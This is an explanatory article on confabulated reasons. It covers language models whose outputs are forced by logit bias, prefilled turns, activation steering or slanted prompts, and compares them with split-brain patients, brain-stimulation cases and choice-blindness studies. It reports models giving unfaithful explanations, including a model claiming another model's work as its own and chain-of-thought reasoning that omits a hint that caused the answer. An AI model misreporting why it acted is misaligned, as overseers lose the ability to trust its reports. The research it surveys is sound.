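# Confabulated reasons when a language model's output is externally forced

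## What counts as a forced output and a confabulated reason

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers can force such a model, in several ways, to give an answer it would not otherwise have given. When they ask the model why it gave that answer, it often replies with fluent reasons that played no part in producing it. Psychologists and philosophers call similar behaviour in people confabulation. Forced outputs are useful because the experimenter introduced the real cause and can check the model's explanation against it, which nobody can do with an ordinary answer.

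Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added a numerical pattern that stands for "bread" to the model's internal state while it processed the sentence. This time the model claimed the word as its own and gave a story about why bread had come to mind, though the story was so strained that the model backed away from it. The two transcripts were identical up to Lindsey's question, so something inside the model caused the different answers.

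### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program then picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats. Once a token is in the text, the model processes it in the same way whether it was sampled or typed by a person.

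Suppose a model has to answer A or B, with scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, and no other token has a real chance. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, A has probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88, and B has 0.12. An experimenter who wants B can add a number, called a logit bias, to B's score (its "logit") just before the model's answer is sampled. Adding 5 gives B a weight of e⁵, about 148.4, against A's unchanged 7.39, and B's probability rises to 0.95. The model still processes the prompt the same way and computes scores of 2 and 0, so whatever in the prompt favoured A still favours A.

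The model computes the scores by passing each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for that token's position in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, each layer can also use results from earlier positions, which the program stores in the cached state, or KV cache, to avoid computing them again. In addition to information about the words, the cache at the position just before an answer contains traces of what the model was about to predict there.

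This matters for an argument in Sarkar (2024), *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, against all self-explanations, meaning a model's statements of why it gives or gave an answer. Sarkar pointed out that a model produces an explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one token after another in another run. If information about the earlier computation is not available to that second run, the explanation cannot reflect it, and Sarkar proposed the word "exoplanation" for text that only has the form of an explanation. The argument therefore depends on the information being unavailable. This is true of the training data and the model's own weights, which a running model cannot look up. It is too strong a claim about activations, because the model can access the cached state, and in the bread case a change to the internal state changed the model's account of itself.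 Experiments are needed to determine whether models use the cached state when they explain a choice.

A chat is a single text with markers that show where each user or model turn begins. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for developers, tells them to send the earlier turns with each request, including the model's own. A developer can therefore send model turns that the model never wrote.

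### Four ways to force an answer

A forced output is all or part of an answer that an experimenter's intervention caused and that the model would probably not have given otherwise. The four main kinds of intervention enter at different points, and the point of entry determines what an honest explanation could draw on.

**Forced tokens.** A logit bias is added to the model's scores after the last layer, before the next token is sampled. OpenAI's reference manual allows values from −100 to 100 and describes the extremes as banning the token or selecting it exclusively. The model's layers never process the bias, so nothing in the cached state represents it. In principle, the model could detect a mismatch between a cached state that favours A and the output B. But ordinary sampling can produce the same mismatch. If A and B are the only candidates and score 2 and 0, B is sampled about 12% of the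 time without any bias, and it leaves exactly the same text and cached state as a forced B. So even a model with perfect access to its own cached state could not tell from a single token whether B was forced or sampled by chance. The most it could truthfully report is that its own computation had favoured A. A long run of improbable tokens would be better evidence of interference.

The bias applies to the whole response, so if the model answers and explains in the same response, the push towards B continues through the explanation. To avoid this, an experimenter has to ask for the reasons in a separate request. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a bias of 5 on the word "microwave" in a sentence about reheating soup, and recommends trying a smaller number if the model repeats the word too often.

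With **prefilled or edited turns**, the experimenter writes text into the model's side of the conversation. A prefill is an unfinished reply that the model continues. Anthropic's example stops at "The best answer is (", so the model supplies the letter; an experimenter who also types the letter has fixed the answer. An edited turn is a whole earlier reply that someone else wrote or altered. In an example from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed as its own some programming work that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done, adding that "I remember the whole thinking process."

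The trace is again a mismatch between the model's predictions and the text. Over a long passage the mismatch can be large, and the style may also contain clues that any outside reader could notice. The intervention has ended by the time the model explains itself, but the inserted words remain in its context, and its next words have to follow on from them. Developers can no longer insert text freely with every model. Some Claude models reject prefilled replies. With the newest Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer who changes the text before a stored block of the model's reasoning gets an error unless the request drops that block. An experimenter who edits that text therefore has to question a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning.

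**Steering.** Activation steering adds a vector, a list of numbers the same length as the activations, to one or more layers while the model runs. Researchers usually get the vector by subtraction. Lindsey, for example, recorded activations just before the model answered a request to talk about a given word, then subtracted the average for other words. The procedure is called concept injection when the vector represents a known concept and the purpose is to see whether the model can report it. Steering enters in the middle of the computation, so it changes everything downstream, including the scores. Successful steering therefore makes the model's own processing favour B, whereas a logit bias leaves it favouring A.

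The altered activations leave a direct trace in the cached state of every token that the model processed with the vector on. The experimenter chooses how long the vector stays on. Lindsey applied the bread vector only to the sentence, before the reply began. A post on the blog vgel.me describes steering a model while it reads the prompt so that the cached state stores the change. In other experiments, the vector stays on while the model writes its reasons, so it affects both the answer and the explanation. If the experimenter sends the transcript back as a new request without the vector, the program recomputes the cached state from the words alone, and the trace disappears.

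**Slanted prompts.** A user's remark that the answer is probably B can move a model's answer from A to B. The remark is ordinary input text, and it usually stays in the conversation while the model explains its answer. Anyone can read it there, but its presence doesn't show whether it changed the answer. This is the mildest kind of forcing, and one could object that models are supposed to respond to text. A slanted prompt counts as forcing only if the model would probably have answered differently without it. A model has less excuse for leaving the remark out of its explanation than for leaving out a logit bias, because it can find the remark without inspecting its own workings.

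### When a reason is confabulated

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's account of confabulation in healthy people carries over fairly well to language models. Her main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to take the pair furthest to the right, and then explained the choice by qualities such as softness or colour. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) identified two necessary features of such cases. People do not know some of the key causes of their choice, and they make a claim about its causes without good grounds. They also make the claim sincerely.

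A language model confabulates when it gives a sincere-seeming explanation that cites reasons that did not cause its output and misses the cause that did. This definition applies whether or not a model can be sincere. A related term is faithfulness, the degree to which a model's explanation of its output names what caused it.

Some definitions are stricter, such as that of the philosopher William Hirstein, who added that a confabulator should know better, meaning that someone whose brain worked properly would recognise the claim as ill-grounded and not make it. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that this condition excludes the explanations people gave in the stocking experiment. They had no introspective access to the effect of position, and nobody can have a duty to know what they cannot find out. The objection is even stronger for a model under a logit bias, because the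 model has access to nothing that would reveal the bias. The definition used here therefore omits Hirstein's condition.

Because the definition is about causes, it can be tested. The experimenter runs the model first with the intervention but without the reason it cites, then with the reason but without the intervention. If the output still appears without the stated reason but not without the intervention, the reason was confabulated. Sampling is random, so the experimenter compares how often the output appears over many runs.

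Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran versions of both halves on five small Gemma and Qwen models, using four sets of two-choice questions. The stated reasons were in the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. For the first half, they replaced this text with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time. For the second half, they looked for a direction in the activations just before the reasoning began that predicted the coming answer, and pushed the activations along it while the model wrote. In most pairings, this flipped answers much more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. In one flipped case, the question was whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The model began from a true premise and answered correctly without the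 push, but with it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer that follows from that.

The Messi case may not be pure confabulation, though it looks like it. Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from answers that they had not steered. In the steered run, the vector may have produced the false premise, which may then have helped to produce the answer. If so, the premise was a real cause of the answer, and the model's account left out only what caused the premise. The test's result also depends on how the experimenter removes the reason. On questions about anachronisms, deleting the reasoning rarely changed the answer, but replacing it with a misleading argument changed the answer more than half the time in every model. Replacement shows that an argument of that kind can change the answer, but not that the model's original argument was influencing it.

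### What confabulation is not

Confabulation differs from lying in that a liar knows the stated reason is not the real one. In people, the difference lies in intention, which is hard to establish for a model, though there can be indirect evidence. If a model writes in its private reasoning that it chose its answer because of the user's hint, but then gives the user a different reason, that reason is not a confabulation.

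Factual hallucination, where a model states something false about the world, is easier to mix up with confabulation, partly because some researchers use the two words for the same thing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist however the prompt or sampling settings are changed, as when the training data lacked the fact. This definition concerns missing knowledge, not what caused the output. Cox and colleagues use the word in a third sense, for cases where the model invents a false premise from which the steered answer follows. They use "non-entailment" for cases where the premises are true but do not support the conclusion.

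Two of Bortolotti's imaginary shoppers show that the truth of a stated reason doesn't determine whether it was confabulated. Sylvia picks the stockings on the right because she wrongly believes they are the brightest. When she gives that reason, she is mistaken about the stockings but accurately reports why she chose them. Freya picks a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it for its softness. She has confabulated, even though the nightgown really is the softest. Some models are in Sylvia's position, in that they change an answer because of a misleading argument and then cite that argument. Their explanation is faithful even though the answer is mistaken.

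A justification can also be good without having played any part in causing the output. For example, a model forced to answer B might then give a valid proof that B is correct. The proof supports B, but it is a confabulation if taken as an explanation of why the model wrote B. A "why" question can be a request for either a justification or a causal explanation, and researchers disagree about which one a model's reply should be treated as giving.

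The last neighbouring case is an explanation that is true but incomplete. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1.5, partly because a fact in the prompt supports B, and the experimenter adds a bias of 1 to B. B's probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62. If B's own score would have been −1 without the fact, then deleting the fact while keeping the bias would lower B's probability to 0.12. The fact and the bias both made a difference, so a model that cites only the fact names a real cause and omits another. Its explanation is incomplete but not confabulated. Weak interventions will produce many more such cases than strong ones, which is a good reason to use strong ones when the aim is to catch confabulation.

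### Two hard cases

Sometimes an experimenter pushes a model toward an answer it would have given anyway. If A already has a probability of 0.88, adding 5 to its score makes it nearly certain, but the model would usually have chosen A without the bias. Its reasons for A may well be the real ones. By the definition above, this is not a forced output, and it provides no evidence about confabulation. Cox and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from questions that a model had answered correctly and judging its reasoning only when steering had made the answer wrong.

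That filter cannot be perfect, because sampling is random. In the first example, the bias raised B from 12 runs in 100 to 95. If both sets of runs had used the same random draws, about one in eight of the B answers under the bias would have been B without it. An experimenter cannot identify those answers by reading a single transcript, so a small share of the explanations marked as confabulated may have been accurate.

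The opposite difficulty arises when a model guesses the true explanation. A model under a logit bias might correctly reply that somebody has probably tampered with its output, but only because its training data contained discussions of such experiments or because the question sounded suspicious. Bortolotti defines confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than its falsehood because a person without the relevant evidence can still hit on the truth by accident. The lucky guess is therefore a confabulation on her account, but not on the causal definition, because it names the actual cause.

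The exact definition of "grounded" matters little, as long as a lucky guess doesn't count as self-knowledge. Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that a good explanation must be properly based on what it explains, as well as coherent and correct. Lindsey gives a more testable version, in which a report is grounded only if it would have been different had the internal state been different. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to do so in training, without inspecting how it is built.

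To check whether a true report was a lucky guess, the experimenter runs the same conversation without the intervention and asks the same question. If the model reports tampering just as often, the true report was luck. If it reports tampering mainly when there was some, the report depends on the interference, but the model may have inferred it from the transcript, where any reader would find a stray "bread" odd. Lindsey therefore also requires that the influence stay internal and not run through the model's visible output. A report that also meets this requirement is evidence of introspective access, a causal route from a model's internal state to its report that does not pass through text an outsider could read.

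## Split-brain patients and others who explain actions they did not initiate

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. An experimenter can then give an instruction to only one hemisphere of such a "split-brain" patient, watch what the patient does, and ask why. This resembles forcing a language model's output, because in both cases the experimenter knows the real cause. Several writers on language models have made this comparison, though the human evidence is less clear-cut than most retellings suggest.

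### Showing each hemisphere something different

Split-brain patients seem ordinary in daily life, and the effects of the operation show only under special testing. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes the method that the psychologist Michael Gazzaniga used in the 1960s. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point where a person is looking. Gazzaniga flashed pictures on one side of a screen for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for patients to turn their eyes towards them. An intact corpus callosum would have passed the information to the other hemisphere.

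In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. Split-brain patients can therefore name an object that appears on the right. They cannot name one that appears on the left, but they can pick it out with the left hand.

### The shovel and the command to walk

In 1978, Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reported the most famous trial. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then had to point to cards that matched what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, for the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, for the snow. When the experimenter asked about the choices, he replied, according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, which Gazzaniga co-wrote: "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken". He added that the shovel was for cleaning out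 the chicken shed. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the speaking hemisphere had seen only the claw and the left hand's choice.

The reply contains both an accurate explanation and a confabulated one. He did choose the chicken because of the claw, but the claw had nothing to do with his choice of the shovel. He sounded just as sure of the second reason as of the first, so a listener who didn't know about the snow scene could not have told which was confabulated. The shovel was still a sensible choice, because the hemisphere that could not speak had seen the snow scene.

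In other trials the experimenters flashed a written command on the left. This required a patient whose right hemisphere could read. One such patient, P.S., could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. LeDoux and his co-authors report that when the command was "stand up", he stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a similar trial with the word "walk", in which the patient got up, started walking and explained that he wanted to get a drink. In both trials only the right hemisphere had read the command, though the patient could tell that he was moving. Šekrst remarks that "I don't know" was the only honest answer.

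P.S. could also answer written questions with his right hemisphere, by picking out Scrabble letters with his left hand. When asked what job he wanted, he spelled "race car driver", although he had said "draftsman" aloud. In principle, an experimenter could also have asked this hemisphere why he stood up, and obtained a second explanation of the same act.

### Gazzaniga's interpreter

The experimenters first explained these remarks with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. A person whose body does something unexpected feels an unpleasant mismatch, and making up a reason relieves it. Gazzaniga later attributed the remarks to a system in the left hemisphere that he called the interpreter, which fits whatever the person perceives and does into a coherent story. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes this system as relying on inference as well as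 language. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* recounts a test of such inference in which the left hemisphere saw a saucepan and then water, and the patient could work out that together they meant boiling water.

Gazzaniga claimed that everyone has an interpreter. In a healthy brain it receives information from both hemispheres, so its stories usually fit the facts and nobody notices it. Split-brain surgery makes it noticeable by cutting off some of that information. Some findings in people with intact brains also support his claim, including the stocking experiment described earlier.

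Even if Gazzaniga is right that everyone has an interpreter, most ordinary explanations could still be accurate. The trials show what the left hemisphere does when it lacks the relevant information. They provide little evidence about how often it errs when it has that information, and in the one part of the claw trial where it had the information, it answered correctly.

### How divided are these patients?

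All of this evidence comes from very few patients. Surgeons rarely perform the full operation today, and the patients differ. In some, surgeons cut every bundle connecting the two halves of the cortex, and in others only the corpus callosum, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the current dispute.

The evidence for confabulation in particular consists largely of memorable remarks. LeDoux and his co-authors write that P.S. "routinely" explained such actions away, which suggests a common behavior but doesn't give a rate. Patients also react in other ways. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed no insight into why. In the standard textbook account, patients are surprised by what the left hand draws, which is not confabulation. The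 question "Why did you do that?" also presupposes a reason, which may encourage people to supply one. To measure the tendency, researchers would have to run many trials, with and without a hidden command, and count admissions of ignorance as well as confabulations.

A larger dispute began in 2017, when Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned how divided these patients are. Patients in this and some earlier experiments could report, aloud or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. The classic account implies that they could say nothing about what appeared on the left. Pinto's patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, regardless of which hand he used or whether he spoke. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

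Researchers disagree about how to explain this. Volz, Gazzaniga and others replied to Pinto that the hemispheres may cue each other through behaviour. A tiny movement of the eyes or face could show one hemisphere where the other had seen something, or which of a few familiar items it was. Corballis and others pointed to connections below the cortex that surgery leaves intact. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. In an older experiment, researchers flashed a digit on Joe's left, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This could be two minds, one guiding the other's guesses, or one person who knows the answer and has trouble finding the word. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

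*Visual integration across fixation* (2023), from Pinto's group, reports that a patient no longer combined the two halves of the visual field automatically but could still do so deliberately. He was unaware that the automatic process had failed.

Most of this is compatible with the shovel story, which requires only that the part of the brain producing speech did not know about the snow, not that the patient had two minds. A patient can detect a flash on the left without knowing what it showed. But the common claim that the speaking hemisphere had no information at all is probably too strong. If the patient knew that something had appeared on his left, he had a clue that his left hand might be responding to it, and his story ignored that clue. If some of the picture's content also reached the speaking hemisphere, the story may have been partly informed by it.

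### Movements caused by an electrode

Electrical stimulation of the brain gives an experimenter more direct control, since the current can move the body when neither hemisphere has a reason to move it. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of awake epilepsy patients to find the areas that an operation should spare. Some disowned the resulting movements, including a woman who said that "my leg moved itself", according to the online textbook page *brain stimulation*. Some patients could suppress the movements, while others could not control them. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes a patient who heard a Beethoven symphony when Penfield stimulated an area near the primary auditory cortex. The patient accused him of secretly turning on a radio, an explanation that was false but did place the cause outside the patient.

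The physiologist José Delgado observed both reactions. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he describes a patient whose right hand closed into a fist whenever current reached the left parietal cortex. The patient knew the movement was involuntary. When asked to keep his fingers straight during the next stimulation, he failed and said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

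Delgado stimulated another patient's internal capsule, a band of fibres deep in the brain. The patient turned his head and moved slowly to one side, as if looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days. The patient regarded the movement as his own and always gave a reason for it. He said he was looking for his slippers, he had heard a noise, he was restless, and he had been looking under the bed.

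Delgado could not tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then justified, or a hallucination that made him look around. If the patient hallucinated a noise and turned towards it, "I heard a noise" gives a real cause of the movement and omits only what caused the noise. The steered model that called Lionel Messi a basketball player raised the same problem. The variety of the patient's answers counts somewhat against hallucination, since a noise and a pair of missing slippers would require different hallucinations, but four remarks from one patient can't settle the question.

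### Why some patients disown and others explain

Both of Delgado's patients had electrodes in their brains, so knowing about the electrodes is evidently not enough to make a patient disown a movement. The site of stimulation seems to matter more. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating the primary motor area, which sends commands towards the muscles, can produce movements that feel imposed from outside. Stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, can produce an urge to move or a movement that patients identify as their own. Fried and colleagues (1991), in *Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation*, mapped this area in 13 epilepsy patients and often saw coordinated movements of several joints. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that in their study a weak current produced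 an urge to move a particular body part, and a stronger current at the same point contracted the muscles.

People can feel that they have acted when they have not. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* describes patients who felt a will to move when surgeons stimulated the parietal lobe. With a stronger current, they claimed to have made movements that never happened. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, surgeons interrupted a hand movement by stimulating either the premotor cortex, which is involved in planning, or an area that processes touch. Only the premotor stimulation left patients unaware that their hand had stopped.

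These results suggest that people attribute a movement to themselves when the current affects the stages that normally prepare or monitor it, but not when the current acts after those stages. The split-brain trials don't fit this neatly. On the usual account, P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had not intended to stand up, yet he claimed the act as his own. Perhaps it also matters whether the movement looks purposeful. People often stand up to stretch, but they rarely clench a fist for five seconds during a conversation. Delgado's patient with the slippers fits both explanations, since his movements looked purposeful and may have come with an intention. To separate the two, a researcher would need to produce a pointless movement along with an urge to make it, or a purposeful-looking movement without an urge.

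Both ideas make predictions about language models. A logit bias acts after the model's last layer, much as stimulation of the primary motor area acts after the decision to move, while activation steering alters the processing that leads up to the answer. If confabulation depends on where the intervention acts, models should tend to disown forced tokens and explain steered ones. Lindsey's model did roughly this with the word "bread", though the word it disowned came from a prefill. If confabulation depends on whether the output looks sensible, a model should explain even a forced token as long as it suits the context. "Bread" was out of place in the conversation, but the answer B is never out of place after a two-choice question, so a model may have as little reason to disown it as P.S. had to disown standing up.

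### The comparison with language models

In an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the interpreter with a model's chain of thought. A model runs many computations in parallel, but its chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps, as the interpreter presents one story about a brain that does many things at once. Barez and colleagues call this "a speculative analogy" and say they are not claiming that models think like humans. They don't think human confabulation excuses models, and they consider it reasonable to hold models to a higher standard because researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way that they may not inspect a person's thoughts.

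Šekrst considers cases in which a hint in the prompt causes a model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentions the hint. She calls this structurally analogous to a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere acts while the left narrates. Her wider argument concerns theories that consciousness depends on a partly inaccurate inner narrative, but she does not claim that models are conscious.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead likens people to language models. It treats human decision-making as pattern completion, which is what a language model does, and cites split-brain patients as evidence because their reasons are consistent with whatever the left hemisphere saw. If this is right, patients and models confabulate by a similar mechanism. But the interpreter and dissonance accounts predict the same remarks, so the split-brain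 trials don't favor pattern completion over them.

The comparison is weakest on access, because the patient's speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow scene, whereas a model explaining itself can draw on its cached state. A logit bias leaves no trace in that state, so a model under one is in much the same position as the patient. But Šekrst's example is a hint in the prompt, which the model can still access. A closer human equivalent would be a patient who saw the snow scene with both hemispheres and still talked about the chicken shed.

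Šekrst notes that Lindsey's models sometimes detected concepts injected into their activations. She describes this result as occasional genuine access surrounded by fluent confabulation, and says that this profile is Gazzaniga's interpreter. But elsewhere she explains the interpreter's stories by its lack of any access to the right hemisphere. Partial access describes the interpreter that Gazzaniga attributes to healthy people better than it describes the one in the split-brain trials.

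Access to information doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Šekrst and Geld discuss natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The first copy receives the activation, so unlike the patient, it isn't missing information. Training rewards it for descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation, but these can still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a model might have the cause of its answer in its cached state but never have learned to report it.

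The left hand picked a suitable tool because the hemisphere controlling it had recognised the snow, so the choice had a true explanation in terms of reasons. A token that a logit bias has pushed to the top has only a mechanical cause, and in this respect Penfield's electrode is the better comparison. Models also have no established counterpart to the motive in Festinger's theory, relief from an unpleasant mismatch. Training is a more obvious source of the model's reasons. As Šekrst points out, developers reward models for giving reasons that people find acceptable, and a model trained this way will probably give such reasons whether or not it has access to the real ones.

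An experimenter can bring a model closer to a split-brain patient's situation by removing the internal trace of the steering, much as surgery cuts the connection between the hemispheres. After steering an answer, the experimenter asks for the reasons twice, once with the cached state intact and once in a new request without the steering vector, which removes the trace. If the explanations are equally wrong in both cases, the model was not using the trace when it was available.

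## Choice blindness in people and in language models

The split-brain patients' mistaken explanations are understandable because the hemisphere that spoke had not seen the command or the snow. But people with intact brains will also give reasons for something they did not do, even when they made the real decision themselves a few seconds earlier. In choice blindness, a person fails to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, and often justifies the choice they never made. The experimenter changes only what the person later sees as the result of their decision.

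### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the pictures face down, slid one across the table, and on some trials asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick with a hidden second picture to give participants the face they had rejected.

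Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Including swaps they identified in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. They did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to look, but no better when the two faces were less alike. When the experimenters described such a swap to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted it.

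Johansson and colleagues had raters compare the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave after a swap, for choices they hadn't made. Without knowing which was which, the raters found both kinds equally emotional, specific and confident. After a swap, people were no more likely to say they had no reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but in only 5% of those reports.

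A few of the reasons people gave fit only the substituted face, such as saying they chose a woman for her dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. These reasons must be confabulations. Other reasons fit only the original face, as when someone praised the chosen woman's smile while holding a picture of a different woman who was not smiling. Many more reasons could have applied to either face, so nobody can tell where they came from.

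Raters found the reports from swapped and unswapped trials similar in tone and detail, which shows that listeners cannot pick out a confabulated reason by how it sounds. This was already true of the patient with the shovel. Johansson and colleagues describe a radical reading, in which the similarity casts suspicion on ordinary reasons too. But a true account and a false one can match in tone and detail, and the experimenters had no way to check what had caused the choices in the unswapped trials.

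### Moral and political opinions

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested choice blindness on opinions, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than a view on which of two strangers is prettier. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements, which were either general moral principles or current issues such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had come away and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two of the statements they then read aloud. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted", while the participant's rating was unchanged.

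Detection was higher than for faces. Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting people who claimed afterwards to have felt something was wrong. But 69% missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice, but even ratings at the end of the scale went uncorrected in 31% of cases. Raters who read only the transcripts could estimate the reversed ratings about as well as genuine ones, so the arguments closely matched the false ratings.

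During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the same laboratory had voters fill in a survey of twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions, then covered their answers with a forged set that favoured the other side (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). The 113 voters given forged answers each had about seven answers altered and explained about four of the altered ones. They corrected 22% of the answers they explained, always saying they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. After the experimenter added up the forged answers in front of them, 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp. Researchers have also reported choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea and the choice of a pension.

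### Whether the swap changes what people want

A person who has just argued for an option may come to like it more. In the Swedish study, voters marked how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line before and after the survey. The marks moved about 16 millimetres towards the forged result, compared with about 2 millimetres in a control group whose answers were unaltered. One voter in ten switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, and another 19% went from firm support to undecided. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to changing coalition, but that figure includes 18% who were undecided from the start.

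The shift does not appear in every study. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no change in voting intention. Participants were also less confident in swapped answers than in genuine ones, even when they had not noticed the swap, which suggests that the original opinion still had some effect.

The change in preference doesn't necessarily last, either. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the participants rated each face separately, and the researchers measured the gap between their ratings of the face they had really chosen and the one they had rejected. In standardised units, the gap was 0.68 when people had only chosen, 0.91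 when they had also explained their real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained the swapped one. Justifying a rejected face therefore narrowed the gap but didn't reverse it. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three gaps were nearly equal.

*Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback on survey answers made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least momentarily. It suggests that people infer what they think from what appear to be their own answers. A language model's input includes its earlier answers, so a similar explanation could apply to it fairly directly.

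### Noticing without saying so

In most of these studies, a person counts as blind to the swap if they do not mention it. This test is weak because people may choose not to mention a swap they noticed, and several results suggest that many do. After Taya and colleagues asked whether there had been any problems with the task, the share of participants who had reported a swap rose from 37.5% to 75%. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that guided questioning about how people had made their choice raised detection, so people often had access to information they would not have used unprompted.

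Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their 41 participants chose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of thirty trials, the screen then showed the wrong photograph for five seconds before participants were asked to explain their choice. Participants objected aloud to 56% of the swaps. When the experimenters later told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet of all the picture pairs, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. They mistook fewer than one genuine trial per person for a swap, so they were not simply guessing. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they said anything.

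Ten of the 41 never objected, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. One looked surprised at the first two swaps, then calmly explained a choice they knew they had not made. Someone who knows the stated choice was never theirs is playing along, which is not quite confabulation, though a listener would hear the same words in either case.

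The case is weaker for black-and-white faces, which the original experiment used. A second group of 23 people objected to 60% of the swaps but later identified only 29% of those they had not mentioned. They may have noticed the others and then forgotten, since strangers' faces are hard to remember, or they may have missed them. The design also gave people more chances to become suspicious, with eight swaps instead of three. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over fully to sleight of hand, where a person would have to doubt their own eyes or accuse the experimenter. They are probably right that published rates of choice blindness are too high. But the effect still has support from people who gave reasons that fit only the substituted face, and from Swedish voters who accepted a stranger's political profile as their own and then changed their voting intention.

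### People who rate AI answers

Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people making these judgements would notice if the reply they chose was swapped for the other one. Fifty online workers each compared twenty pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their selection, and asked them to justify the choice.

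The workers did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. But only 21% of the 200 justifications drew on the substituted reply. In one of these, a worker who had chosen a reply linking Lucifer to the planet Venus praised the substitute as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet. Another 34.5% described the reply the worker had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. A further 35.5% were too vague to trace to either reply, and the remaining 9% were the objections.

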